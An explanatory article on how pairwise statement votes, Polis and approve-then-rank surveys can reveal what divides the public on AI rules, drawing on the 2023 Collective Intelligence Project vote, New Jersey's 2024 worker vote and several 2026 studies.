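# Using pairwise votes on statements to find what divides the public on AI rules

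## What pairwise statement voting is and why to look for division before drafting

Pairwise statement voting is a way of asking a large group of people what they want. Each participant sees two short statements, picks one, and then gets another two. The organisers rank the statements by how often each one wins. New York City has used the method to collect ideas for a sustainability plan, and in 2023 and 2024 organisers used it to ask the public about rules for artificial intelligence (AI). The same votes can also show which statements people disagree about, but finding them requires more analysis than counting wins.

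### From one vote to a win rate

The Collective Intelligence Project, a US nonprofit, asked 1,000 Americans to finish a sentence about "making AI safe for the public" that broke off at "I want to make sure" (*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report*, 2023). One possible ending was "The language model does not pretend to be human" (a language model is a program that writes text, like the one behind ChatGPT). Another was "That it is used to help (not hurt) people". A participant who sees these two together and clicks on the second gives the second a win and the first a loss. The vote doesn't show whether the participant likes both statements, dislikes both or barely cares. If the participant has to pick one anyway, the question is called a forced choice.

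The pool is the set of all statements that can appear in a vote. The Collective Intelligence Project wrote 92 of them, called seed statements, before voting opened so that the first participants had something to vote on. Participants added another 44, bringing the pool to 136. A survey that lets participants add statements for later participants to vote on is called a wiki survey, after Wikipedia.

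A statement's win rate is the percentage of its votes that it wins. If a statement appears in 200 votes and wins 134, its win rate is 67. The top score in the 2023 vote, whose organisers called the win rate a "Priority Score", was also 67. In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik and Levy (2012) interpret the number as the estimated chance that the statement beats a randomly chosen rival for a randomly chosen participant. A win rate therefore depends on which other statements are in the pool. A score of 35 means that participants usually preferred the other statement, not that 65% of people oppose this one.

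The website that Salganik and Levy built, All Our Ideas, adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to every statement:

score = 100 × (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

This barely changes the score of a statement with 200 votes. But a statement with no votes starts at 50, and a single win raises it to 67.

Almost nobody votes on every pair. A pool of 136 statements contains 136 × 135 / 2 = 9,180 pairs, so a participant who casts 40 votes covers less than half of one percent of them. Such sparse votes do little harm to win rates, which combine everybody's votes on a statement, but do more harm to the search for division, which depends on how each person's votes relate to one another.

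### Two statements at 50

Take an invented pool of three statements about AI:

- A regulator approves every powerful AI model before release.
- AI companies publish a yearly report on how people use their models.
- AI companies decide for themselves when to release a model.

Half of the participants prefer three statements in one order, and the other half prefer them in the reverse order. Everybody votes on all three pairs, so each pair splits 50–50 and all three statements have the same win rate.

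| Statement | Everyone | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Yearly report | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Companies decide | 50 | 0 | 100 |

Everyone ranks the yearly report in the middle, while half the population ranks approval before release first and the other half ranks it last. The two statements tie in a ranking by popularity, but approval before release has the highest possible divisiveness, meaning how far a statement's standing differs between parts of the population.

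*Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares the two-camp population with one in which all six possible orders of three alternatives are equally common. The second population has no camps, but every pair splits 50–50 in both. So even the full table of pairwise results can be identical for a public split into two opposing camps and a public whose opinions have no pattern at all.

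The two populations differ in how each person's votes on different pairs are linked. In the two-camp population, everyone who prefers approval to the yearly report also prefers approval to letting companies decide, and nobody who prefers the report to approval does. In the scattered population, two thirds of the first group and one third of the second prefer approval to letting companies decide. An organiser can detect this difference only by storing each participant's votes together, not just the totals for each pair.

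Real votes produce near-ties of this kind. Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data*, asked volunteers in Brazil and France to judge policies from that year's presidential candidates. In Brazil, a statement proposing health policies for women, LGBTQIA+ people, disabled people and other vulnerable groups had a win rate of 49.2 overall, but 58.4 among left-wing participants and 20.7 among right-wing participants. A statement about encouraging research on medicines ranked two places higher, with an overall win rate of 50.2. The two overall figures don't show whether either statement is contested.

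The 49.2 also depends on who took part. Left-wing participants supplied nearly four times as many preferences as right-wing ones; if the two sides had counted equally, their average would have been about 40. *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences* (Endriss, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which six people rank a proposal first and another six rank it last. The proposal is not divisive within either group but is the most divisive one in the combined group of twelve, so an organiser who recruited only the first six would report it as everyone's first choice.

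Divisive statements don't always have win rates near 50, so a drafter can't rely on the middle of the ranking to find them. When Navarrete and colleagues calculated divisiveness from the votes alone, the most divisive French statement was a call for an assembly to write a new constitution, which ranked 11th of 120 with a win rate of 65.4. Across all the statements, win rate accounted for less than 3% of the variation in divisiveness in France and about 12% in Brazil. The volunteers weren't representative of either country, since they leaned left and most were highly educated men, so the figures are weak evidence about French or Brazilian voters. But they do show that a statement can be both popular and divisive in the same set of votes.

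A score of 50 can also arise because the statement is new or because individual participants are torn, even if they are neither lukewarm nor split into opposing camps. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model people who hold several strong priorities at once, and argue that forcing them to choose between two such priorities can distort their answers. Someone who cares deeply about both openness and security might vote almost at random between them, which would look like indifference in the totals.

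### What a drafter does with the difference

The drafter is whoever has to turn public input into rules, perhaps in a ministry, a standards body or an AI company. The drafter can settle the yearly report on practical grounds, such as cost and ease of enforcement, and few people will feel that they have lost. But any single wording on approval before release favors one side. That rule may need open debate, a compromise such as approval only for the most powerful models, or two alternative clauses for someone with a mandate to choose between.

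A drafter who works down a popularity ranking can miss divisions over both high-ranked and low-ranked statements. The French call for a new constitution would have looked like a point of agreement. In Brazil, a statement about expanding privatisation ranked 52nd of 67, so a draft built from the top twenty would have dropped it without discussion. Yet it was the first priority of right-wing participants, with a win rate of 74.9 among them and 12 among the left.

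Navarrete and colleagues give two reasons to look for divisive statements. First, they can help groups bargain, since a group may accept a proposal that it ranks low but that matters to the other side, and get something in return. Second, people who disagree about an issue may see it differently, so the issue deserves discussion. The researchers describe divisiveness as an input for deliberation, not a criterion for deciding which statements win.

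Pairwise votes show which statement people preferred but not how strongly they felt, and the bargaining argument depends on strength of feeling. Privatisation's win rate of 12 on the left could equally mean that people there have more urgent concerns and might well trade, or that they firmly oppose privatisation and would not. A drafter who hopes for a deal therefore has to ask them how strongly they feel about it.

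Endriss lists three uses for identifying divisive proposals. An online platform for public debate could pick out the most divisive ones to encourage further discussion, or to explain what keeps a population from reaching consensus. It could also detect "political posturing", where somebody dwells on divisive issues and neglects those on which people share an interest. Candidates may have an incentive to do this, according to Navarrete and colleagues, because backing a popular measure like a higher minimum wage reveals little about their political identity. Drafters therefore have a reason not to judge a rule's importance by how much argument it attracts.

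Looking for division also carries a risk. Navarrete and colleagues cite cross-country research in which polarised discussion of a topic tended to make citizens think it more important, and publishing a list of the most divisive AI rules could have the same effect. That seems a better argument for publishing the list carefully than for drafting without one. The disagreement exists whether or not anyone measures it, and drafters who learn of it only after finishing the text have fewer ways to respond.

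### Where the method comes from

Paired comparison started in psychology as a way to put things on a scale. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the Chicago psychologist L. L. Thurstone measured how serious people thought various crimes were. He gave 266 students a list of 19 offences arranged in all 171 possible pairs and told them to underline the more serious offence in each pair, even if they had to guess. Nearly all the students completed the whole list, so few votes were missing.

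Thurstone wanted to find one position on the scale for each offence. He assumed that each offence had an average seriousness for the whole group and that extreme judgments were rarer than judgments near that average. He called this "a weak point in the argument". It rules out the possibility that the group is split into two camps over an offence. The paper later estimated a separate spread for each offence (0.438 for seduction, 0.613 for forgery), but each was still a spread around a single centre.

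The step from the classroom to the public came much later. All Our Ideas grew out of a 2008 project with Princeton's student government, which wanted to collect and rank students' ideas, and the website opened to everyone in 2010. Its builders wanted the numbers that a survey gives and also the surprises that come up in an interview. Salganik and Levy set out three principles for such a wiki survey:

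- It should be greedy, which means that it takes as much or as little as each person will give. In their two case studies, a rule of exactly ten votes per person would have thrown away about three quarters of the votes.
- It should be collaborative, so that participants can add statements of their own. The New York survey began with 25 seed statements and ended with 269 statements in the pool. Participants had written eight of the ten that scored highest.
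- It should be adaptive, using the votes so far to decide what to ask next. The website, for example, shows pairs with few votes more often, so that new statements catch up.

Pairwise voting suits all three principles because each vote is a small contribution and new statements are easy to add. It also makes people set priorities, because they can't rate every idea as equally good.

One drawback is that votes are sparse. The New York survey collected 31,893 responses from 1,436 people, and its final pool contained 36,046 pairs, so there was less than one response per pair. Salganik and Levy had no vote for roughly nine in ten combinations of a person and a statement, so their statistical model estimated the missing opinions from other people's votes. The model assumed that opinions on each statement cluster around a single average, with the same spread for every statement. The scores hardly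 changed when they halved or doubled that spread. But a model that gives every statement the same spread cannot show that one statement splits people more than another. They suspected that this part of the model would cause their biggest problems, and suggested estimating a separate spread for each statement.

In 2022, Navarrete and colleagues introduced the first measure of a statement's divisiveness that needs only the votes, so organisers don't have to know anyone's age or party. Each pair of statements splits participants into those who chose one and those who chose the other. A statement is divisive if, across many pairs, it does very well in one group and badly in the other. In *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation*, Colley, Grandi and colleagues (2023) then studied how reliable such measures remain when people state only some of their preferences, and how someone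 could manipulate the measures.

### The steps in order

An organiser who wants to find out what divides the public before drafting works through these steps:

1. Choose the voting format. Pairs are one option among several, and the choice limits what the organiser can calculate afterwards.
2. Write the question and the statements. A division over a subject that no statement mentions will not appear in the votes.
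3. Decide which pairs each participant sees and how many votes to collect.
4. Recruit the participants, and allow for differences in how they answer. If one camp stays away, its disagreement stays away too.
5. Calculate how divisive each statement is, either between known groups such as party supporters or from the votes alone.
6. Confirm the largest divisions with new questions, since sparse votes can produce a split by chance.
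7. Use the result in the draft, by opening a divided point to debate, looking for a compromise or writing out the options.

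## Two public exercises on AI that used pairwise votes

The Collective Intelligence Project ran its vote on AI in June 2023, and the state of New Jersey ran another in the summer of 2024. Both organisers wanted a ranked list of priorities and published one, but neither published any measure of division. Still, the size of each pool and what is known about the voters are enough to work out what kinds of disagreement such a ranking could hide.

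### The 2023 vote on making AI safe

The Collective Intelligence Project wanted to know for which risks AI companies should build evaluations, which are tests of how a language model behaves. OpenAI joined as a "committed audience", which meant it would attend a discussion with participants and respond to the findings. The 1,000 participants matched the US population on age, gender, income and region. The recruiters told them the results would inform decisions at leading AI companies.

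The organisers' 92 seed statements covered the kinds of harm, the people affected, and who should measure and reduce the harm. Under moderation rules set in advance, the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and anything that nobody could act on, such as "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". The last rule suits a list of tests to build, but it meant the vote couldn't measure how many participants would rather stop AI than regulate it.

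These were the five highest and five lowest statements, most of them shortened here:

| What participants wanted to make sure of | Win rate |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI and don't over-rely on it | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| Controls check facts, detect hate speech and block harmful answers | 64 |
| AI helps people and doesn't hurt them | 64 |
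| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and developers are transparent | 63 |
| People don't get too attached to chatbots as partners or friends | 37 |
| The model "does just repeat what the person using it will agree with" | 37 |
| "AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons" | 35 |
| AI models are as free to speak as people are | 33 |
| "Get rid of regulations and disclaimers on just let it run wild" | 20 |

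(The statement about repeating what the user will agree with seems to have lost a "not". If participants saw it in this form, they voted on the opposite of what its writer meant.)

Participants wrote all of the top five, although they wrote only 44 of the 136 statements. If authorship made no difference, that would happen about three times in a thousand. Perhaps participants put common worries into words better than the organisers did. But statements that join a vote late tend to collect fewer votes, and a score based on few votes can be well above or below 50 by luck. The organisers' report contains no vote counts, so it's hard to know how much luck contributed.

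The list ranks statements by priority, which is what a win rate measures, although the organisers describe it as running from most to least "agreed-upon". Almost everyone may consider emotional attachment to chatbots a problem and still find planned violence more urgent. An organiser has to ask about a statement on its own to find out how many people agree with it.

The same problem affects the main finding, that people want regulation and "categorically reject" a "Wild West". The option of letting AI run wild lost heavily, with a win rate of 20, but that rate could come from a sizeable minority who chose it every time or from nearly everyone choosing it occasionally.

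The statement comparing AI to nuclear weapons lost almost two thirds of its votes, so strict regulation also did badly. "Sufficient" regulation, which scored 66, can mean whatever amount each participant has in mind. A drafter can conclude that many people consider some kind of rules a priority, but can't tell much from the scores about how strict those rules could be before they split the public.

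The organisers also sorted the statements into 15 categories and compared their average scores. From highest to lowest, these were oversight, understanding, governance, misuse, performance and truthfulness, advanced AI, the structure of the industry, diversity and inclusion, social and economic effects, legality, ethics and behavior, cognitive impact, wellbeing, accessibility, and non-interference. They concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk.

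Non-interference, the category for complaints about overbearing rules, came last by a wide margin, but it contained only three statements. If the statement that scored 20 was one of them, as its subject suggests, the category would have averaged only 37 even if the other two had scored 45. The organisers also published a chart of how widely statements' scores varied within each category. Because the chart compares statements rather than people, a wide spread doesn't mean that participants disagreed about the category.

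It isn't entirely clear whose votes produced the scores. In its response, printed in the same report, OpenAI mentions that it sent the poll to some ChatGPT users. The organisers don't say whether they pooled those users' votes with those of the representative sample. *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), an account by Citizens Foundation, which now maintains All Our Ideas, doesn't settle the question either.

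Pooling could have changed the ranking. Suppose the sample cast 40,000 votes and ChatGPT users cast another 20,000. A statement that won 60% of its votes in the sample and 45% among the ChatGPT users would get a combined score of 55. Separate voting links would have avoided the problem and let the organisers compare ChatGPT users' priorities with the general public's.

After the vote, six participants met OpenAI at a roundtable. The organisers had contacted the first few people who expressed interest, talked to each for 15 to 30 minutes, and picked six who were serious and available. One participant, who used ChatGPT every day, compared it to GPS, which had made people stop memorising routes, and saw herself "falling into that same trap". A conversation like this helps explain why over-reliance ranked first, but it's a poor way to find disagreement, because the organisers picked people for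 their interest and not because they had voted differently.

In its response, OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation. It pointed to its current work, including grants to ten teams testing ways to gather public input. It promised research and partnerships in line with the recommendations but did not promise any particular rule or test.

The organisers could still look for division in the 2023 votes if they kept each person's votes linked to that person's age, gender, income and region. (Party isn't among the characteristics they list.) The comparisons would be rough because only about 125 participants were aged 18 to 24 and about 186 were 65 or older. If each cast 40 votes, the younger group would have voted about 74 times on each statement and the older group about 109 times. Chance alone could then easily produce a 10-point gap between the two groups, and sometimes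 a 15-point one.

### New Jersey's vote on AI and work

New Jersey asked about a narrower subject, the effect of generative AI on jobs. On 24 July 2024, the Governor's Office invited private-sector workers to vote anonymously until 7 August (*Murphy Administration Seeks NJ Worker Input on Generative AI*, 2024). A task force of officials and outside experts gave the results in its *Report to the Governor on Artificial Intelligence* for the State of New Jersey. Over three weeks, a little longer than announced, 2,200 workers submitted nearly 68,000 responses in English or Spanish. The task force notes that this was not a representative survey.

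Language models wrote the first version of the statements. The Policy Synth toolkit ran thousands of web searches, took the main points from hundreds of white papers, and helped turn them into short statements. Human experts then edited the language, according to the New Jersey Artificial Intelligence Task Force's voting page, *Over the next five years, what will be the biggest effect*. This produced 59 challenges, such as job losses, and 37 opportunities, such as new kinds of work.

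Citizens Foundation's *New Jersey AI Task Force* (2024) describes all 96 statements as "potential problems", but the Task Force's breakdown into good and bad effects is better for interpreting the ranking, because the mix matters. The invitation, the New Jersey Office of Innovation's *AI and You* (2024), also encouraged voters to add ideas, but the Task Force's results cover only 96 statements, the same number that Policy Synth had produced.

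People voted on what they expected to be generative AI's biggest effect on the state's workforce over the next five years. The instruction in the invitation was to pick the option that was "more important", while the one on the voting page was to pick the option that would have "a bigger impact". Neither instruction was about what the state should do. Two workers can make the same forecast and want opposite rules, or want the same rule for different reasons. Even a clear division over these statements would therefore be only indirect evidence of a division over AI rules.

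The prediction that privacy laws will struggle to keep pace with AI surveillance ranked first. The next four were that workers will feel less secure in their jobs, older workers will face more unemployment, displaced workers will struggle financially, and AI will take over entry-level tasks. Almost all of the top 50 were about harm, so the bottom 46 can include only about nine challenges, along with nearly all of the opportunities.

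The Task Force called the public's responses "overwhelmingly pessimistic". That is a fair description of the list, but the same list could come from two very different groups of workers:

- **A split workforce.** When a challenge appears beside an opportunity, 70% of workers always pick the challenge and 30% always pick the opportunity.
- **A uniform workforce.** Every worker picks the challenge 70% of the time.

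Suppose that people in both workforces have no favorites among the challenges or among the opportunities. The average challenge then has a win rate of about 58 and the average opportunity about 38 in each workforce. A ranking would put the challenges on top both times, so readers couldn't tell from it that nearly a third of workers were consistent optimists.

The individual votes could distinguish the split workforce from the uniform one, if the site stored them by participant. The 96 statements form 4,560 pairs, of which 2,183 contain one challenge and one opportunity. The average participant answered about 31 times, and so would have seen roughly 15 of these pairs. In the split workforce, a participant would pick the challenge in all 15 or in none, while in the uniform workforce most people would pick it in about ten or eleven.

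Real voters would be messier than either group. Still, this suggests that New Jersey had enough data to look for one broad division, between optimists and pessimists, even though each worker saw less than 1% of the pairs. Finding a division over one particular statement would be harder, because the average participant would have seen only about half of the statements.

Workers may have been less uniformly gloomy than the ranking suggests. In a state survey of public-sector employees shortly before the vote, 67% of respondents believed generative AI would bring more positive than negative changes for workers, and only 25% feared job displacement over the next three to five years. About 5,200 of the 64,000 recipients responded, so the survey wasn't representative either. The questions also differed, and someone can expect AI to do more good than harm overall while still naming job loss as its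 biggest single effect. The results may differ because of the workers who took part, the questions or both.

The Task Force used the ranking. Policy Synth generated 1,101 policy ideas for 15 problem areas that workers had ranked highly, and another 1,451 for 20 areas it had identified from online sources. The working group on jobs then chose eight problem areas, including older workers and surveillance, and took the five best ideas for each. It combined and cut these 40 ideas to reach its recommendations.

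How much the vote changed the final text is harder to judge. The executive summary lists four workforce recommendations: AI skills training, a better career-advice website, support for people changing jobs, and help for small businesses. None of them addresses surveillance of workers, although the prediction about surveillance ranked first. (A separate chapter recommends privacy protections for the state government's own use of AI.)

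Citizens Foundation's *From 2,200 Worker Voices to AI Policy* (2025) also lists free AI training for public servants among the steps New Jersey took on the recommendations. But the workers' vote can't have been the reason for the training. On the day the Governor's Office invited workers to vote, it announced that the training was already running and that the public-sector survey had shaped it.

### Choices between policies and values in 2026

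Two studies from 2026 also had people choose between two options at a time, but with so few options that every participant could see all of them. Both studies compared groups.

In June 2026, an advocacy group polled 1,007 likely US voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Three of the poll's questions compared three policies with one another: mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI, a ban on systems more powerful than today's, and no regulation.

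| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

If we leave out the people who chose neither and weight each question equally, standards have a win rate of 83, the ban 51 and no regulation 15. The ban's score is similar to the ambiguous scores near 50 in the Brazilian vote, but with only three options we can work out more from the totals. Only 21% of voters preferred the ban to standards, so at most 21% can have ranked it first. Only 17% preferred no regulation to the ban, so at most 17% can have ranked it last. That leaves at least 62% who ranked it neither first nor last, so its score doesn't come from two large groups, one ranking it first and the other last.

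The 21% of voters who preferred a ban on more powerful systems even to mandatory standards also suggest what the 2023 organisers may have missed when they removed the statement against AI as a whole, though such a ban is a milder demand than opposing all AI.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. The standards option mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, while the no-regulation option put all responsibility on users, and few people would find those equally attractive. Results also depended on the alternative offered. In the poll, 57% chose to ban a local data center when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but support for the identically worded ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data center with safeguards. An organiser who left the safeguards option out of the pool would have reported a majority for a ban.

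The AI Policy Institute found its widest split between age groups, on a question about feelings rather than policy. Among voters under 35, 41% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. The widest gap between Democrats and Republicans was 11 points, over controls on AI exports.

*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) also found that politics explained little about what people want AI assistants to put first. The researchers chose five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy (letting users decide for themselves) and equity. They wrote a scenario for each of the ten possible pairs. In one, a user with few savings asks for help with a resignation letter after a bad day at work. The assistant can first go through the user's finances and options (helpfulness) or simply write the letter (autonomy).

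Each participant saw every pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. The researchers counted a choice only if the participant made it both times, which happened for 79% of pairs. Participants took about nine seconds longer on pairs where they switched answers, and they switched more often in the scenarios that took everyone longer. The researchers therefore think switching reflects indifference more than carelessness.

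The 1,649 US adults in the final sample gave the five values nearly equal weight on average, about 20% each for four of them and 16% for equity. But individuals had different priorities, with safety first for 32.6% of people, honesty for 22.6%, autonomy for 19.2%, helpfulness for 18.1% and equity for 7.6%. Political identity had almost no connection with a person's top value (0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1). The differences didn't follow any other single dividing line either, so sorting people into two camps would have missed most of them.

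At least a fifth of the people counted as putting safety first must have had it tied with another value, so the 32.6% depends partly on how the researchers broke ties. Each person made at most ten choices that counted, so a lead of one choice is worth at least 0.1 on the researchers' scale, but safety's average lead among these people was only 0.079. Few people put equity first, but their average lead was much larger, at 0.203.

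Mitic and colleagues gave the same scenarios to 27 AI models and kept the 23 that answered most consistently. None of the 23 put helpfulness or autonomy first, although 37% of the participants did. A drafter could use a result like this to ask whether AI companies should offer assistants with different priorities. But each pair of values appeared in only one scenario, so the comparison between helpfulness and autonomy is based only on the resignation letter. People might well choose differently if the user wanted help with a tattoo or a loan.

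## Choosing the voting format

The organisers in 2023 and in New Jersey both used pairwise votes, so they learned which statements people preferred but not which ones they would accept. Two other formats record acceptance. On Polis, an open-source online platform, participants see one statement at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. In an approve-then-rank vote, participants mark the statements they approve, then rank them.

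### A hundred people and two rules

Suppose a hundred people vote on two rules. Rule X makes AI companies report serious accidents, and rule Y makes them label AI-made images. Everybody accepts both rules, but fifty think X is more urgent and fifty think Y is. The pairwise vote comes out 50–50, which looks as divided as a vote can be, but in an agree-or-disagree vote both rules get 100% agreement.

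Suppose instead that all hundred prefer X to Y, but fifty reject both rules because they don't want any new duties for AI companies. X wins the pairwise vote 100–0, which looks like unanimous support, but the agree-or-disagree vote shows that half the people oppose each rule.

| What the organiser sees | All accept both, half put X first | All prefer X, half reject both |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise vote, X against Y | 50–50 | 100–0 |
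| Agree with X | 100% | 50% |
| Agree with Y | 100% | 50% |
| Approve-then-rank | 100 people rank both, 50–50 | 50 people rank both, all with X first |

A division over priority is a disagreement about what should come first. A division over acceptance is a disagreement about whether to have a rule at all. If people differ only over priority, the drafter can usually put both rules in the text, since reporting accidents doesn't stop anyone from labelling images. If they differ over acceptance, a text with both rules leaves the same fifty people opposed to both. (When two rules exclude each other, as a ban and a licence for the same system do, the drafter can't escape a division over priority so easily.)

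Pairwise votes can detect some rejection if the pool is larger. Suppose it also includes rule Z, a government complaints line that everyone accepts. The fifty opponents of X and Y rank Z first, and the fifty supporters rank it last. X then wins 100% of its pairings among supporters and 50% among opponents, so it looks divisive. But the votes would be exactly the same if the opponents accepted X and merely thought a complaints line was more urgent.

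### How Polis sorts people into groups

Organisers in Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to consult the public about Uber, and Anthropic later used it to draft principles for a language model. *Understanding Americans' Views on AI* (Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill) describes a Polis survey of more than 1,000 Americans. Participants cast 87,317 votes, about 77 each, on roughly 150 seed statements and 1,000 statements of their own. The average participant therefore voted on less than 7% of the statements.

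Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the software gets from such votes to groups. (The American survey used a newer version, Polis 2.0, which may differ in detail.)

1. Make a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Leave out anyone with fewer than seven votes.
2. Fill each gap with the average vote on that statement.
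3. Turn the table into a flat map on which people who vote alike are close together. The technique, principal component analysis, finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most. People with many gaps land near the middle, because their rows consist mostly of averages. The software corrects for this by multiplying each person's distance from the middle by √(statements in the pool / statements voted on), which for 77 votes out of 1,150 is almost four.
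4. Divide the map into groups of neighbours. The software tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated ones.
5. Find the statements that set each group apart. For each group, estimate the chance that a member agrees with a statement as (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2), and divide it by the same estimate for everyone else.

The American survey produced groups of 773 and 273 people, and an average statement got about 76 votes. Suppose 58 of those votes came from the larger group, with 47 agreeing, and 18 from the smaller, with 7 agreeing. Adding 1 to each group's agreements and 2 to its votes gives estimates of 48/60 = 0.8 and 8/20 = 0.4, so members of the larger group were twice as likely to agree. But with only 18 votes, the smaller group's figure could easily be off by 20 points. *Representative Comments*, in the Computational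 Democracy Project's Polis documentation, explains that the software also weighs how statistically certain the gap between the groups is, which makes it harder for a few votes to put a statement at the top of the list.

Polis also looks for common ground by multiplying the groups' estimated agreement rates. The statement above scores 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. A statement that 60% of each group agrees with scores 0.36 and ranks higher, although fewer people agree with it overall.

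According to Kroner Dale and colleagues, the larger group wanted AI regulation of all kinds. The smaller group included more Republicans, worried somewhat more about government overreach and was more optimistic about AI. Both groups agreed that "AI must be regulated to prevent misuse" and wanted social media to label AI-made posts. So the groups don't seem to disagree about whether to regulate AI at all, and a drafter could start from labelling with some confidence. But the drafter couldn't tell from agreement alone whether labelling should come before, for example, help for people who lose their jobs.

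The two groups don't show that Americans form two camps on AI, because the software always produces between two and five groups, even if everyone belongs in one. The number of groups also depends partly on the order in which votes arrived, since each update during voting starts from the previous grouping. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 Polis conversations and got a different number in 42 of them. Gelauff doesn't argue that the new numbers are better, but recommends that organisers run their own analysis after voting closes.

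Filling in missing votes raises a more basic problem. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects that it attributes attitudes to participants who never expressed them. In a survey where the average person didn't vote on 93% of the statements, most of the values are filled in. These values are only averages, and they aren't counted as votes when reporting how many people agreed, but they do affect how people are grouped.

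Polis reports also include a "divisiveness" score, which is easy to misread. In *Divisiveness/consensus metric in automatic report*, a member of the project explained that it measures how well a statement predicts where people fall on the map. A statement that splits participants evenly can get a low score if the split doesn't follow the main groups. A drafter who wants to know which rules people disagree on should therefore also look at the agree and disagree counts.

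### Approving first and ranking second

The French and Brazilian platforms that Navarrete and colleagues built in 2022 used approve-then-rank. In France, each screen showed four, five or six proposals. Participants approved, disapproved or abstained on each, then ranked the ones they had approved. In Brazil, the researchers assigned people at random to screens of five proposals or to ordinary pairs.

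The researchers then converted the answers into pairs in two ways:

- Every proposal a person approved beat every proposal that person disapproved, even if the two had never appeared on the same screen. Abstentions didn't count.
- Within a ranking, each proposal beat all the ones below it. A ranking of four proposals gives six pairs.

The first conversion produces many pairs from few answers. Someone who approves 30 proposals and disapproves 30 gives 60 answers, which become 900 pairs. In France, fewer than 2,000 people produced 1,705,104 pairs, an average of at least 850 each. In Brazil, nearly 750 people produced 157,280, an average of about 210 each. When New Yorkers voted on one pair at a time, they averaged 22 pairs each.

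Those 850 pairs carry less information than 850 separate votes, though. If the person with 30 approvals changes one of them to a disapproval, 30 pairs disappear and 29 new ones replace them, so one accidental vote change affects 59 pairs. The approval pairs also mix acceptance with priority, since a person may reject a rule outright or just not care for it.

Navarrete and colleagues dropped the approval pairs from their analysis of divisiveness because these made up about 90% of the French total and would have dominated the result. That left 217,034 pairs in France (at least 108 per person) and 49,390 in Brazil (about 66 per person). These per-person counts are still three to five times the New York figure, and people had compared the proposals in these pairs directly.

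Dropping the approvals excludes anyone who rejected a proposal from its divisiveness score, because French participants ranked only proposals they had approved. The French scores therefore measure division over a proposal's priority among people who approve of it. To find division over whether a proposal is acceptable, an organiser has to count disapprovals separately in the approval data.

### What speaks for pairs and against them

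The best argument for pairwise votes is that they force people to set priorities. A ministry with money for only three inspectors learns little from hearing that the public wants all twenty kinds of inspection. Small and colleagues, who built Polis, concede that it does less well at ranking, and they call the pairwise tool All Our Ideas ideal for choosing between ideas that people generally accept but prioritise differently.

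Salganik and Levy add that pairs are hard to manipulate, because participants can't choose which statements they see. Someone who wants to push one statement up a long list has to vote on many other pairs before that statement appears. Salganik and Levy also found that voting on pairs is reasonably enjoyable.

Pairwise votes are also quick. Citizens Foundation advertises them as taking seconds, which is plausible for short statements. That makes them faster than ranking, but hardly faster than Polis. In the conversations that Gelauff studied, the median participant cast 28 votes in a first session and the median session lasted about four minutes, which suggests eight or nine seconds per vote.

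Another advantage of pairwise voting is that people who tend to agree with whatever they read have to turn one statement down, whereas on Polis they raise the score of every statement. Gelauff's figures are at least consistent with such a habit. More people agreed than disagreed with 81.7% of the statements, and at least a tenth of participants agreed with everything they voted on in their first session, though many may have voted only a few times.

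Another explanation is that participants may write statements that most people like. They do seem better at this than organisers, since 17% of votes on participants' statements were disagreements, compared with 29% on the opening seed statements. The software is also more likely to show popular statements next. After ten votes, a statement everyone agreed with gets 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one everyone disagreed with. A bug switched this preference off between March 2025 and July 2026. The preference matters to anyone looking for division because statements that people reject collect few votes.

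The main argument against pairwise votes is that they don't record whether a voter rejects a statement. A "can't decide" button, like the one on All Our Ideas, doesn't solve this, because people click it for different reasons.

Each pairwise vote also yields little information. It has two possible results, while a ranking of five statements has 120 and covers ten pairs. With a pool of 150 statements, a participant who casts 77 votes answers about half of the questions on Polis, but would cover less than 1% of the possible pairs by voting on pairs instead.

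*How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, a 2025 study of budget votes, notes that earlier research found a trade-off between voting formats, in which simpler formats take less effort but record coarser preferences. Ouaguenouni and colleagues similarly conclude from a mathematical analysis that short questions work better with a large crowd, while rankings work better with fewer but more patient people.

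They also point to an option in between, which is to ask which of three statements a person likes best. An organiser can do this with two linked pairwise votes, by putting the winner of one pair against the third statement. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that the totals for pairs and groups of three are enough to calculate a statement's divisiveness, so the organiser wouldn't need to store any individual's votes. In the earlier example of two opposing camps, half the people would like approval before release best of the three, compared with a third if all six orders were equally common.

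### Tests of one format against another

Gelauff notes that publications comparing digital participation methods are rare. The French and Brazilian data come closest to a direct test with political proposals. Navarrete and colleagues compared the order of proposals by approvals with the order by rankings, and found correlations of only 0.3 in France and 0.379 in Brazil. A correlation of 0.3 on their measure means that the two lists put about 65% of pairs of proposals in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. In France, a plan for 100% renewable energy came first by approvals and 12th by rankings, apparently because participants liked it but had more urgent wishes.

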